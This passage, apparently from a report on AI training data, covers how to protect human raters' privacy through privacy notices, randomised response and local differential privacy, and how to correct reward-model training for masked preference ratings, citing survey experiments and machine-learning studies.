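| Replied | 56.0% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Reported any sexual abuse (of those who replied) | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Had a mental health visit in the past year (of those who replied) | 54.1% | 65.2% | 33.3% |

The differences in response could easily be due to chance, and privacy had no significant effect on how many sensitive questions people skipped. But the trial had only about 108 men in each group, so it could have missed a real difference of ten points. Money had a clearer effect on response, with 68.1% replying for $20 and 52.8% for $10, but the larger payment didn't significantly increase disclosure.

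The postcard group did not report the most sexual abuse, which suggests that privacy didn't simply make people more honest. Murdoch and colleagues suspect that each condition attracted different men. The visits in the last row, which came from official records, fit that explanation, but part of the gap already existed when the men were assigned. Among everyone assigned to the postcard group, 37.7% had made such a visit, compared with 54.1% in the envelope group. Nobody could check the men's answers, so the trial can't show which condition produced the most accurate ones.

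The researchers disguised a short code on each questionnaire as part of the return address so they could compare men who replied with men who didn't. The code stood for traits such as age group and branch of service, and thousands of veterans could share the same one, so it didn't identify anyone. But a distrustful rater who found a hidden code on an "anonymous" form might never trust the collector again.

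### When reassurance raises suspicion

An elaborate privacy assurance can make people wonder why they need it. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, tested this in Germany with surveys about harmless subjects. Among 48 students, those given a data protection leaflet expected more personal and threatening questions than the others did, and thought their data more likely to fall into the wrong hands. A one-sentence promise of anonymity had no such effect.

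In a postal experiment by the same researchers, 41.9% of people agreed to take part without a leaflet and 22.2% with one. A smaller share of those who agreed without a leaflet returned the questionnaire, so the final return rates were closer, at 25.8% without a leaflet and 19.0% with one. The difference was four questionnaires among 125 people, which could easily be chance.

Later evidence is mixed. Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy*, invited 2,623 students to an online survey and varied how prominently they presented privacy rights. None of the changes they tested (a longer email, bold type and a compulsory checkbox) made a significant difference in their main analysis. They warn against combining the long email with the checkbox, but about 24% of people who got both gave up, the same share as among those who got neither.

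In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010) sent letters stating the chance that someone would connect the person's name with their answers. The return rate was 31.9% when the stated chance was one in ten and 29.9% when it was one in a million, so the number made little difference. When the letters also listed possible harms, such as a partner discovering an affair, the rates fell to 24.0% and 28.7%, respectively.

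*The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) found that formal privacy notices reduced consumers' trust in a company, but not when consumers already had a reason to distrust it or when the notice included signs of goodwill. Notices may not have this effect on raters who already distrust the collector, since they probably already have the fears a notice might raise in others.

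For most rating work, a sensible compromise is one plain sentence in the invitation, with a link to full details and any notice the law requires. The details should be candid. For example, Van der Haer and Meidert told students in their survey that someone could in theory identify them from a combination of answers, and that the university had promised not to try.

### Limits on what ratings are for

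Raters who object to what their ratings will build need to know who the client is and what the ratings are for. But telling them the purpose may change their ratings. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from WashU, describes experiments in which people played a game where they could turn down an unfair split of a few dollars. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

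In a follow-up, *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) found this change only among people who read the details of how the AI would use their data. Most chose not to read them. A collector who names the purpose may therefore get ratings from two groups, one thinking about the finished model and one not. Recording who opened the details would let the collector compare the two groups.

A contract can ban other uses, such as selling the ratings or using them to monitor workers. But if only the developer and its vendor sign, the rater may be unable to enforce the ban or even read it. A stronger contract would give raters, or an organisation acting for them, the right to sue, and would bind anyone who later buys the data. An outside auditor could check the developer's training records against the permitted uses. The auditor can't prove that no secret copy exists, but staff would have to falsify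 records to hide one.

Hagen, in *Survey*, reports on a study of which protections affected 3,539 US adults' willingness to share health data. Consent mattered most, followed by the right to have data deleted, then oversight by regulators and transparency. The choices were hypothetical, and health data is more personal than most ratings.

Anonymity makes it hard for raters to withdraw their answers. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) could withdraw their data by contacting the researchers through Prolific, the platform that recruited them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) includes an example of a dataset that had no link between people and answers, so the researchers told annotators in advance that they could not withdraw an answer after giving it. Under the one-time code arrangement, raters can keep their entry code and quote it to have their batch deleted without giving a name.

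Raters could also have a say in how the developer uses the data. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) interviewed people who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could, and one stressed that continuing to work on a platform shouldn't count as consent. Elected representatives with a veto over new uses would give raters more control than an advisory panel. Nobody appears to have tested whether giving raters a say makes their ratings more honest.

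### What training makes irreversible

A developer can delete a rating from its files at any time, but it can't simply take the rating out of a trained model. Training on thousands of ratings repeatedly adjusts the same numbers, so no part of the model comes from one rater alone. The sure way to remove a rating's influence is to go back to a version that wasn't trained on it and train again without it. The developer would have to do the same for any later model that learned from the first one's outputs. The developer is unlikely to retrain its models for one person, and if it has released a model for download, it can't recall the copies.

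The right to withdraw therefore needs a deadline. A collector could tell raters that they can delete their ratings until training starts on a stated date, and that if they withdraw later, it will leave their ratings out of future training but can't remove them from existing models. It could also hold new ratings for a few weeks before using them, to give raters time to change their minds.

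## Masking individual answers with randomised response

Keeping names and ratings apart protects raters only as long as nobody holds a secret list linking the two. Randomised response protects them even if such a list exists, because it changes some answers at random before the collector receives them. The collector may know that a particular rater clicked on output B, but it can't be sure that the rater preferred B. It can still estimate what raters prefer as a group.

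### From a spinner to a preference rating

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for survey questions that people tend to dodge. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) describes his device, a spinner that stopped at the letter A with a known probability and otherwise at B. Each letter stood for a group, such as people who had done something embarrassing and people who hadn't. The interviewee used the spinner where the interviewer couldn't see it and said only whether it had stopped at their own group's letter. The interviewer heard a yes or a no without knowing which group it referred to.

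A rater can mask their answer with two coins. The rater reads both outputs, decides which is better, and then tosses the coins where the collector can't see them. If both land heads, the rater clicks the output they like less. Otherwise they click the one they prefer. The collector therefore receives the true choice with probability p = 3/4 and the opposite choice with probability 1/4.

Masking a quality rating takes more noise than masking a yes-or-no answer, because there are more possible wrong answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, a device that gives the same level of protection as the two coins would report the true score only 3/7 of the time (43%) and each of the other four scores 1/7 of the time.

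### How much a masked answer reveals

Local differential privacy is a way of measuring this protection. A masking device satisfies it at level ε if, for any two true answers y and y′ and any report z,

P(report z, given true answer y) ≤ e^ε × P(report z, given true answer y′)

In words, no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. With two outputs, a report of A has probability p if the rater prefers A and 1 − p if the rater prefers B. The largest ratio is therefore p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to e^ε and solving for p gives

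p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For the two coins the ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the collector initially thought there was a 10% chance that a particular rater preferred B, the odds were 1 to 9. A report of B can at most triple those odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%, so the collector would still think the rater probably didn't prefer B. An unmasked report would have revealed the rater's preference.

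In central differential privacy, the collector stores raters' true answers and adds noise only to what it releases, such as a total. This needs far less noise than randomised response. For a count of 1,000 raters at the same ε, the collector would add a random error of about 1.3 raters, or 0.13 percentage points, compared with about 2.7 points if each rater flips a pair of coins. But the central version doesn't protect raters from the collector itself, or from a court or hacker who could get the stored answers. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study the local version for preference ratings, where noise is added before the collector receives the answers, because some raters may be unwilling, or legally unable, to hand over their raw answers.

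The guarantee covers one rating at a time, and it weakens as a rater's answers accumulate. Suppose a rater uses the two coins to mask 40 comparisons of political answers. If the rater truly prefers the same side every time, about 30 of the 40 reports will favour it, compared with about 20 for someone with evenly mixed views, so the collector can easily tell the two apart. Across all 40 ratings, the guarantee weakens to 40 × ln 3, or about 44, which is no real protection. Keeping the total at ln 3 would mean an ε of about 0.03 for each rating, and the collector would need about 5,300 times as many ratings for the same precision. It makes more sense to mask only the few items that raters fear to answer, and to give each rater just one or two of them.

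A collector can also uncover a rater's true answer by asking the same question repeatedly, since it will come up more often than the false one. If an item appears twice, the rater should repeat the first masked answer instead of tossing the coins again.

### Recovering what the group prefers

Let π be the true share of raters who prefer A and λ the share who report A. Reports of A come from raters who prefer A and report truthfully, and from raters who prefer B and report the opposite:

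λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator, which Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, set out along with its variance:

estimated π = (observed λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p = 3/4 and 55% of reports favour A. The estimated share of raters who prefer A is then (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.60, or 60%. This estimate is right on average if every rater follows the device's instructions.

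Masking makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.5 here, doubles any chance error in the observed share. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without masking. The collector needs about four times as many masked ratings to match the precision of unmasked ones.

In terms of ε, the multiplier 1/(2p − 1) equals

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

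and the variance of the estimate is c(ε)² × λ(1 − λ)/n for n raters. The inflation factor c(ε)² is the basic price of masking. Wu and colleagues put the same thing the other way round: n masked ratings carry about as much information as n/c(ε)² unmasked ones. The last column below is for a pair that splits raters 60 to 40.

| ε | Chance of reporting the true choice | c(ε)² | Masked ratings needed to match 1,000 unmasked |
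|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 | 17,300 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 | 4,800 |
| 1.1 (two coins) | 75% | 4.0 | 4,100 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 | 1,200 |

Masking raises the number of ratings needed by a larger factor when most raters prefer the same output. If 90% prefer A, the two coins raise the number by a factor of 9.3, because unmasked ratings would have varied little and the coins add random variation.

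Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many raters would lie without a mask. Suppose that 60% prefer A and that, when asked directly, a fifth of those who prefer B say A because it looks safer. The direct estimate is 60 + 8 = 68%, and asking more people doesn't change it. The usual way to compare a biased estimate with a noisy one is mean squared error, the square of the bias plus the variance:

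- Direct question: 0.08² + 0.2176/n
- Masked question, if everyone follows the device: 0.99/n

The masked question has the lower error with more than about 121 raters. With 100 raters, the direct question is slightly better, with a typical error of 9.3 points against 9.9. With 1,000, the typical error is 8.1 points for the direct question and 3.1 for the masked one. But if only one in 20 of those who prefer B would lie, masking doesn't lower the error until there are about 1,900 raters. Few collectors gather that many ratings of a single pair, so the gain would have to come from fitting a reward model to masked ratings of many pairs.

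### When raters ignore the device

The calculation for masking assumes that raters follow the coin flips. If 10% of them, with the same mix of views as everyone else, ignore the coins and always report A, the share of reports for A rises from 55% to 59.5%. The estimator doubles this 4.5-point error, so the estimate rises from 60% to 69%. If the same 10% always answered A to a direct question, the result would be 64%.

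The raters most likely to ignore the coins are those who prefer B and are afraid to report it. The table shows what happens if 60 of 100 raters prefer A, 40 prefer B, and eight of those 40 want to hide their preference.

| How the collector asks | What the eight do | Estimated share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Say A | 68% |
| With coins | Follow the coins | 60% |
| With coins | Ignore them and report A | 72% |
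| With software that does the flipping | Enter A as their true choice | 68% |

If the coins don't reassure these eight raters, masking makes the result worse than asking directly. Each B supporter who ignores the coins distorts the estimate one and a half times as much as one who lies to a direct question, so the coins reduce the bias only if they persuade more than a third of the would-be liars. Software that flips answers automatically avoids the extra distortion because even a rater who lies can't skip the randomisation, but raters then have to trust the software.

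Random clicking pulls the estimate towards 50% by the same amount with or without a mask, and the distortion is larger for lopsided pairs.

### Evidence from survey questions

Nobody appears to have tested whether masking makes people rate AI outputs more honestly. The evidence comes from surveys about behaviour such as fraud, drug use and cheating in exams.

The strictest tests use people whose true answer the researchers already know from records. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six such studies, in which every person had the trait in question, so a wrong answer meant a false denial. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by telephone, 47% on a questionnaire and 62% on a computer, though the last three figures come from one study each. The gap between 38% and 42% is well within the margin of error. Five of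 the studies also asked people directly, and randomised response did better in three and worse in two. In a Dutch study of benefit fraud, randomised response cut false denials from at least 75% to just over 50%.

The same meta-analysis covers 32 studies in which the researchers didn't know the true answers. They mostly assumed that people underreport bad behaviour, and treated whichever method got more admissions as the more accurate. By that standard, randomised response did better on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive questions. Results varied widely between studies for reasons that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues couldn't explain, and they concluded that researchers did not yet have adequate control over the method.

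More recent research has focused on the crosswise model, a version that needs no coins or dice. Respondents see two yes-or-no questions, one sensitive and one harmless, and report only whether their answers are the same. A rater might see "Do you prefer output A?" next to "Was your mother born in January, February or March?" About a quarter of people would say yes to the second question, and the collector doesn't know which ones. Mathematically, this is Warner's method with p = 1/4. If 60% of raters prefer A, then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 45% should answer "same", and the estimator recovers the 60% from that 45%.

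Two meta-analyses found that the crosswise model gets more admissions than direct questions. Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found an average difference of 4.88 points across 141 questions, with a smaller difference in general-population samples. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies and judged the method better than direct questioning, with a larger advantage for more sensitive behaviour.

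Random clicking could explain much of this. If a tenth of respondents clicked at random on questions where almost everyone's true answer was no, that alone would add nearly five points. Sagoe and colleagues measured sensitivity by how far the answers to the direct question were from 50%. Random clicks distort results most when answers are far from 50%, so they would create an apparent benefit that grows with "sensitivity" even if nobody had become more honest. They would also produce little difference near 50%, which is what Sagoe and colleagues found.

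### False admissions

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, looked for random clicking by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost nobody has experienced. When asked directly, nobody said they had received a donated organ, and two of 547 people said they had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model's estimates were 8% and 5%. Wolter and Diekmann (2021) used the same approach in two larger surveys in Germany and Switzerland and got crosswise estimates of up to 15% for traits that nobody had. They attributed these errors to people who sped through the survey and to problems with the harmless questions. Estimates from the list experiment, a different masking method, averaged close to the correct answer of zero.

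Höglinger and Jann (2018) recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *More is not always better*, the study closest to rating work. They had the workers play a dice game for a $2 bonus, then asked them whether they had reported the result honestly. In one version, players predicted the roll in their heads, so nobody could catch them cheating. Since one prediction in six should be right by luck, the researchers could work out that about 25% had cheated.

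When asked directly, 10% of the cheaters admitted it. With the crosswise model, almost 30% did, which is the best evidence that masking can make online workers more candid. But the model also counted about 11% of the honest players as cheaters. Its overall estimate of just over 15% was closer to the true rate than the direct estimate of below 5%, but about half of that 15% came from honest players.

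Höglinger and Jann also tried two older methods. In the forced-response version, people chosen at random must answer yes or no regardless of the truth. In the unrelated-question version, people chosen at random answer a harmless question instead. Neither got significantly more cheaters to admit it than direct questions did. In a second game, where the computer recorded the roll, the forced-response estimate of the share who cheated was slightly below zero. That is impossible, so some people must have answered no when told to answer yes. About 70% of cheaters in that game admitted it when asked directly, probably because they realised that the researchers could check. All three masked versions got fewer admissions. The differences could be due to chance, but masking may also protect people who want to lie.

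Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, separated honesty from random clicking by asking residents of Konstanz, Germany, whether they had donated blood. People tend to exaggerate this, so more honest answers should lower the reported rate, while random clicking should raise it towards 50%. Direct questions gave 11% and the crosswise model gave 22%, though Red Cross records suggested a true figure below 4%. None of their five experiments showed a verifiable gain in honesty.

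Such errors distort preference ratings more when raters are less evenly split. If random clicking caused all of the false positives in the dice game, about 22% of players were clicking at random. That share would barely change a 60–40 split, but it would turn a true 95% preference for output A into 85%, so the reward model would learn that a clearly better answer was only moderately better.

### Understanding and trust

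Confusion is one likely cause of these errors. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch tested fuller instructions and comprehension questions in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, and they stress the need for such checks and for simpler wording for less educated respondents. A collector has more time to train raters than a pollster has to train respondents, but practice alone doesn't seem to help. Walzenbach and Hinz found that people who had met the crosswise model in earlier surveys gave no better answers than people who hadn't, and in one of three comparisons the experienced group's answers were significantly worse. The researchers suspect that the strange format makes people worry about privacy when they otherwise wouldn't.

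People who understand the method may still not follow it, because they fear that a harmless answer will look like an admission. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) report nine experiments on this fear in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. Someone who has done nothing wrong may have to answer yes because of a coin flip, and some people refuse. This fear pushed several estimates below those from direct questions, and some below zero. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or the researchers described it that way, and it shrank when they made a small change to the method that eased the fear.

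A rater who depends on the collector for work risks losing money as well as being embarrassed. In the earlier example, a rater who gave an honest but unwelcome answer could expect to lose 40 cents. Suppose the collector penalises every report of B, even those dictated by the coins. A rater who prefers B and obeys the coins reports B three-quarters of the time, so their expected loss is 30 cents, only 10 cents less than without masking. A rater who prefers A now expects to lose 10 cents instead of nothing, because the coins sometimes make them report B. Both do better by always reporting A. The collector therefore has to promise not to use masked answers to score, pay or suspend individual raters. If its quality software flags people who often disagree with the majority, it must exclude the masked items.

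### What the rater must be able to check

Coins are easy to trust because the rater can see them land and the collector can't. But the rater has to toss them before touching the screen. Otherwise, tracking software of the kind alleged in the noyb complaints could record the rater choosing A and then switching to B.

A rater without coins can randomise their answers with a fact the collector doesn't know. Höglinger and Jann asked some of their respondents to think of an acquaintance and use the first digit of that person's house number, which is between 1 and 5 about 78% of the time. A rater could think of a different acquaintance for each item, then answer truthfully if the digit is between 1 and 5 and give the opposite answer otherwise. The rater's own birthday would be a poor choice if the platform has a copy of their passport. Using the same fact for every item is also risky, because a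 collector who discovers it can unmask all the rater's answers.

Software is faster than coins but harder to check. It has to run on the rater's own device and randomise the answer before sending anything. The random numbers must also come from that device, because a collector that supplies them can recover the original answers. Outside experts would need to inspect the code and confirm that raters' devices run the version they inspected.

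Raters can test the stated probability themselves if the software shows them what it is about to send. Someone who enters A 100 times in a practice session should see A come out about 75 times, and a count below 66 or above 84 would be suspicious. This test doesn't prove that the software behaves the same way on real items. It also can't detect a second, hidden message carrying the true answer, so an expert would also have to examine the network traffic.

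The collector shouldn't ask raters to explain a masked choice, since a comment praising output A reveals the true preference whatever the device reported.

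## Training a reward model on masked ratings

Warner's estimator corrects the result for one pair of outputs at a time. When each pair has only one rating, developers have to make the correction while training the reward model.

### What happens without a correction

Suppose raters mask their answers with two coins, so that each report is true with probability p = 3/4 (ε = ln 3). If the developer trains on the reports as if they were all true, the reward model learns score differences that are too small, because the reports are closer to an even split than the raters' real preferences.

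| True score difference | Raters who prefer A | Masked reports of A | Difference learned without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |

The learned reward difference can't exceed 1.1, however strongly raters agree, because at most three-quarters of the reports favour A on average. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) proves that masking shrinks the difference at every ε.

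Doubling all the scores afterwards doesn't fix this shrinkage, because large differences shrink by a larger factor than small ones. The learned differences are also inconsistent. Suppose A truly leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. The leads estimated from the masked ratings are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C, and 1.05 for A over C, but scores have to add up, so the first two would put A ahead of C by 1.60.

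If raters mask only the items they are afraid to answer, rating differences shrink only on those items. The finished model would then learn raters' views on recipes at full strength and their views on politics at half strength or less.

### Correcting the prediction

The remedy is to leave the masked data alone and change what the reward model predicts. For each pair, training goes through these steps:

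1. The reward model scores both answers. Suppose A leads by 1.05.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that lead into P = 0.74, the chance that a rater prefers A.
3. The developer replaces P with (2p − 1)P + (1 − p). Here that is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.25 = 0.62, the chance that a rater's masked report favours A.
4. Training compares this 0.62 with the report and adjusts the scores to make all the reports together as probable as possible. This is ordinary maximum likelihood.

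Suppose 620 of 1,000 masked ratings favour A. Without the correction, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. But a true lead of 0.49 would produce only about 560 masked ratings for A. The corrected method estimates a lead of 1.05, because that would produce 620 and makes the observed ratings about 1,600 times as probable as a lead of 0.49 does.

Each rating can have its own p. For an unmasked rating p is 1, which leaves P unchanged, so the developer can train on masked and unmasked ratings together.

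The correction also makes training less sensitive to unexpected reports. If the reward model already scores A higher than B by 4 and a rater reports preferring B, ordinary training would push the scores strongly towards B. Corrected training pushes them only about 1/29 as much, because the report is much more likely to be due to the coins than to a real preference for B.

### The dispute over the method

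Maximum likelihood training minimises a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual report. Chowdhury and colleagues doubted that this loss was good enough for masked ratings, even with the corrected probability. They could bound its error only when ε was larger than the biggest score difference the model could produce. If scores can differ by as much as 4, ε would have to exceed 4, and the device would then flip fewer than 2% of answers.

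They designed a replacement. For a report of A, its value is

−p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

where P is still the chance that the rater really prefers A. Averaged over the coin tosses, this equals 2p − 1 times the ordinary loss on the rater's true answer, so the flipped answers cancel out. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that it works at every ε. In the example with 1,000 ratings, it also gives a lead of 1.05.

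Weng and colleagues then proved that the replacement is unnecessary. Standard theory limits the error in maximum likelihood's predictions of the masked reports. This error is exactly 2p − 1 times the error in predicting real preferences, so dividing the limit by 2p − 1 gives a limit on the latter. The restriction on ε came from the earlier proof, not from the loss itself.

Their main bound is for a method that trains the language model directly on masked preferences, though they show that the same argument covers reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

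J(M*) − J(M) ≲ κ × c(ε) × √(ln(N/δ) / n)

The left side is the gap in average reward between a comparison model M* and the trained model M. On the right, n is the number of ratings, N is the number of candidate models that training could choose from, and κ is larger when the rated answers are unlike those M* would give. The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor. The gap shrinks with the square root of n, and masking multiplies it by c(ε), which is 2 for the two coins. Apart from the dependence on κ, no method can improve on this bound.

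The bound shows how the error scales but not how large it will be, because κ also grows exponentially with the highest possible score. If scores run from 0 to 5, that alone contributes a factor of about 22,000. The proof also assumes that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Weng and colleagues compared the losses on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences. They kept only pairs with exactly one safe answer, treated that answer as preferred, and trained GPT2-large, a small older model, on 1,442 pairs. At ε = 0.5, the device flips 38% of labels. A larger model, used as a judge, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's 61.5% of the time with the corrected likelihood, 62.0% with the replacement loss and 61.6% with a squared error. Results varied by two to three percentage points between runs, so the differences between the losses were too small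 to distinguish them. The researchers didn't run the test without masking or without a correction, so they didn't measure the effect of either.

### Lying to the device and overriding it

So far, we have assumed that every rater answers truthfully and follows the device. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when some don't. In its model, each rating has a probability α, below one half, of coming from an unknown bad source instead of the rater's true preference. This corruption can happen before masking, as when a rater who prefers B enters A into the masking software, or after masking, as when a rater's coins point to B but the rater clicks A.

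The order matters, as the error terms in Weng and colleagues' improved bounds show. Each term adds to the sampling error, and collecting more ratings doesn't reduce the term.

| What the rater does | Order | Added error | With α = 5% and ε = ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to the device | Corruption, then masking | α | 0.05 |
| Overrides its output | Masking, then corruption | c(ε)α | 0.10 |

Correcting for the coins doubles any distortion in the reports. The coins halve the effect of a lie told to the device, so the correction only restores it to its original size. They don't halve the effect of an override, so the correction doubles it. The gap widens with stronger masking, and at ε = 0.5 the same 5% of overrides counts as 0.20. These numbers are relative sizes, since κ multiplies them too. Zhou and colleagues had weaker bounds with square roots, which would give 0.22 and 0.32 in the last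 column.

The guarantees hold for squared error, which limits how much one false rating can count. Without masking, a model that is 99.9% sure of A has a log loss of 6.9 when a rater reports B, whereas the squared error on a probability never exceeds 1. Weng and colleagues leave open whether log loss has a similar guarantee. With the two coins, the corrected log loss can't exceed 1.4, so log loss may be safer with masking than without it. A developer who expects false ratings still has a theoretical reason to prefer squared error, which doesn't require knowing α or the order of corruption.

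This model of corruption fits frightened raters only partly. It allows for one-sided lying, since the bad source may always answer A, but α isn't the share of false ratings. In the earlier example where 60% of raters prefer A, a fifth of the others say A because it looks safer, so 8% of all ratings are false. To produce the same result, α must be 0.2, because the bad source also replaces a fifth of the answers from people who would have said A anyway. The factor c(ε) is also a worst case. In the earlier example with eight frightened raters, ignoring the coins did one and a half times as much damage as lying to the software, not twice as much.

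The guarantee covers average performance, so it is more misleading where fear affects only a few subjects. Suppose 2% of prompts are about the government, and lying raises the error on those by 20 points. The overall error rises by only 0.4 points, even though the reward model has learned the wrong preferences on the prompts that raters feared. The model of corruption also assumes that false ratings are independent, which they aren't if raters have heard the same rumours.

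The developer can't work out α from the ratings either. A falsified 68% for A looks the same as an honest 68%, so squared error can limit the damage from falsified ratings but can't identify or correct them.

### How much usefulness survives masking

In all the experiments here, researchers masked labels in existing datasets. The raters had no reason to lie, and masking could not have made them more honest, so the results show how much masking harms reward model training but don't measure any benefit from more honest ratings.

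Wu and colleagues ran the test closest to the method described here. They masked 38,821 preferences between chat answers, fitted a reward model with the corrected likelihood, and used it to train Llama-3.2-1B. By their formula, the masked ratings were as informative as about 97 unmasked ones at ε = 0.1, 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2. The trained model was no better than the starting model at ε = 0.1 and clearly better at ε = 2. It was still well behind a model trained on unmasked ratings, but that model was trained with a different method, so masking may not explain the whole gap.

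Ranked lists contain more information than pairs, but they also reveal more about the rater. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the rater's device ranks eight answers privately and sends only a list of four "desirable" ones, picked at random with higher odds for those near the top of the ranking. Most mistakes therefore involve middling answers, while standard randomised response is just as likely to mislabel the best answer as the fifth best. Averaged over four tests, the new method beat randomised response by 1.8 to 3.2 points on Qwen2-0.5B and by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the larger Mistral-7B. The rankings came from a reward model, so the tests did not include the carelessness and disagreement found in human ratings.

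*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) compares three privacy methods on 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and social norms. The models had to predict a group's median answer. Randomised response altered that median, the second method drew an answer at random with popular answers more likely, and the third added noise to the training updates. Without masking, Qwen3.5-9B's average error was 9.2% of the answer scale. Its lowest average error was 8.9% with randomised response, 12.9% with the random draw and 14.5% with noisy training updates.

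Those best results came with almost no privacy, at ε = 16, 32 and 513. At ε = 16, randomised response on a four-option question changes fewer than one label in a million. This design also gives the collector everyone's raw answers, so it wouldn't reassure a rater who distrusts the collector.

Qi and colleagues also tested stronger masking on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers by country. With strong masking, the models' top answer had an average probability below 51%, compared with 58% for the most popular answer among real people. Qi and colleagues see this as preserving a diversity of views, but training without the correction, as they did, would flatten the predictions anyway.

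The table compares results by ε, in percentages. The last row shows similarity to people's answers, and the other rows show win rates. A dash means there was no test.

| Experiment | Starting model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 or 3 | ε = 5 | No masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 53.8 | 53.0 | 55.4 | – | 60.7 | – | 70.4 |
| Weng and colleagues, GPT2-large | 50 | – | 61.5 | – | – | – | – |
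| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B, new method | 50 | – | 51.2 | 52.9 | 59.6 | – | 60.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Mistral-7B, new method | 50 | – | 85.2 | 85.3 | 86.7 | – | 87.1 |
| Qi and colleagues, GlobalOpinionQA, randomised response | 68.6 | – | – | 74.8 | – | 83.6 | 84.3 |

Qwen2-0.5B keeps 89% of the gain from unmasked training at ε = 3, but this drops to 27% at ε = 1. On GlobalOpinionQA, the share drops from 96% at ε = 5 to 39% at ε = 1. The two coins, at ε = 1.1, are near the bottom of both drops. Mistral-7B is an exception, since it keeps 95% of its gain even at ε = 0.5. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) also reports favourable results, with performance comparable to training without privacy protection on several benchmarks.

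No single value of ε is safe, because a developer can offset masking by collecting more ratings. Below about ε = 1, halving ε means collecting roughly four times as many ratings.

### What masking leaves exposed

Masking hides which answer a rater preferred, but the collector still sees the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues treat prompts as public, which is reasonable when the developer gives hired raters a standard set, but not when people rate replies to their own questions. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Those details could identify the person even without a name, and the rating adds little to what the prompt already reveals.

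Cho and Sun protect the whole record by adding noise while training the reward model. They then use the reward model to choose among answers from an unchanged language model. This limits what outsiders can learn from the finished system, but the collector has still read the prompt.

Masking the ratings also leaves raters' comments and their participation exposed. If a collector recruits people with HIV to judge medical answers, the list of raters is more sensitive than any of their ratings.

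Once a rating is masked, the collector can train any number of models on it without weakening the protection, provided the collector never sees the original answer. Collecting more ratings from the same person weakens the protection, because the privacy losses add up. Chen and colleagues calculate that ten ranked lists at ε = 1 each bring the total privacy loss to 10. That figure covers protecting the position of only one answer in each list. Protecting the complete rankings of eight answers could bring the total to 70.

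A collector can learn a rater's preference from far fewer ratings than the 40 political comparisons in the earlier example. Suppose a rater always prefers the same side on ten related items, and the collector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the rater prefers side B. If eight of the ten two-coin reports favour B, that chance rises to 99%.

If a rater's total privacy loss must stay at ln 3, one masked rating carries a quarter as much information as an unmasked one, while ten masked ratings that share the total carry only 3% as much between them. Anonymity makes this limit harder to enforce, because a collector that can't recognise returning raters can't count how many ratings each has given, so the rater's own device would have to keep the count.

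## Paying for honest ratings that nobody can check

Masking makes an honest answer safer, but it doesn't give raters a reason to read carefully. With flat pay, a rater earns the same for a considered judgement, a random click or a lie. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment schemes and points out that a rater who cares only about money would never make even a small effort for flat pay. The collector can't pay for correct answers either, because a preference has no correct answer to check. Peer prediction instead bases each rater's pay on how their ratings compare with other people's.

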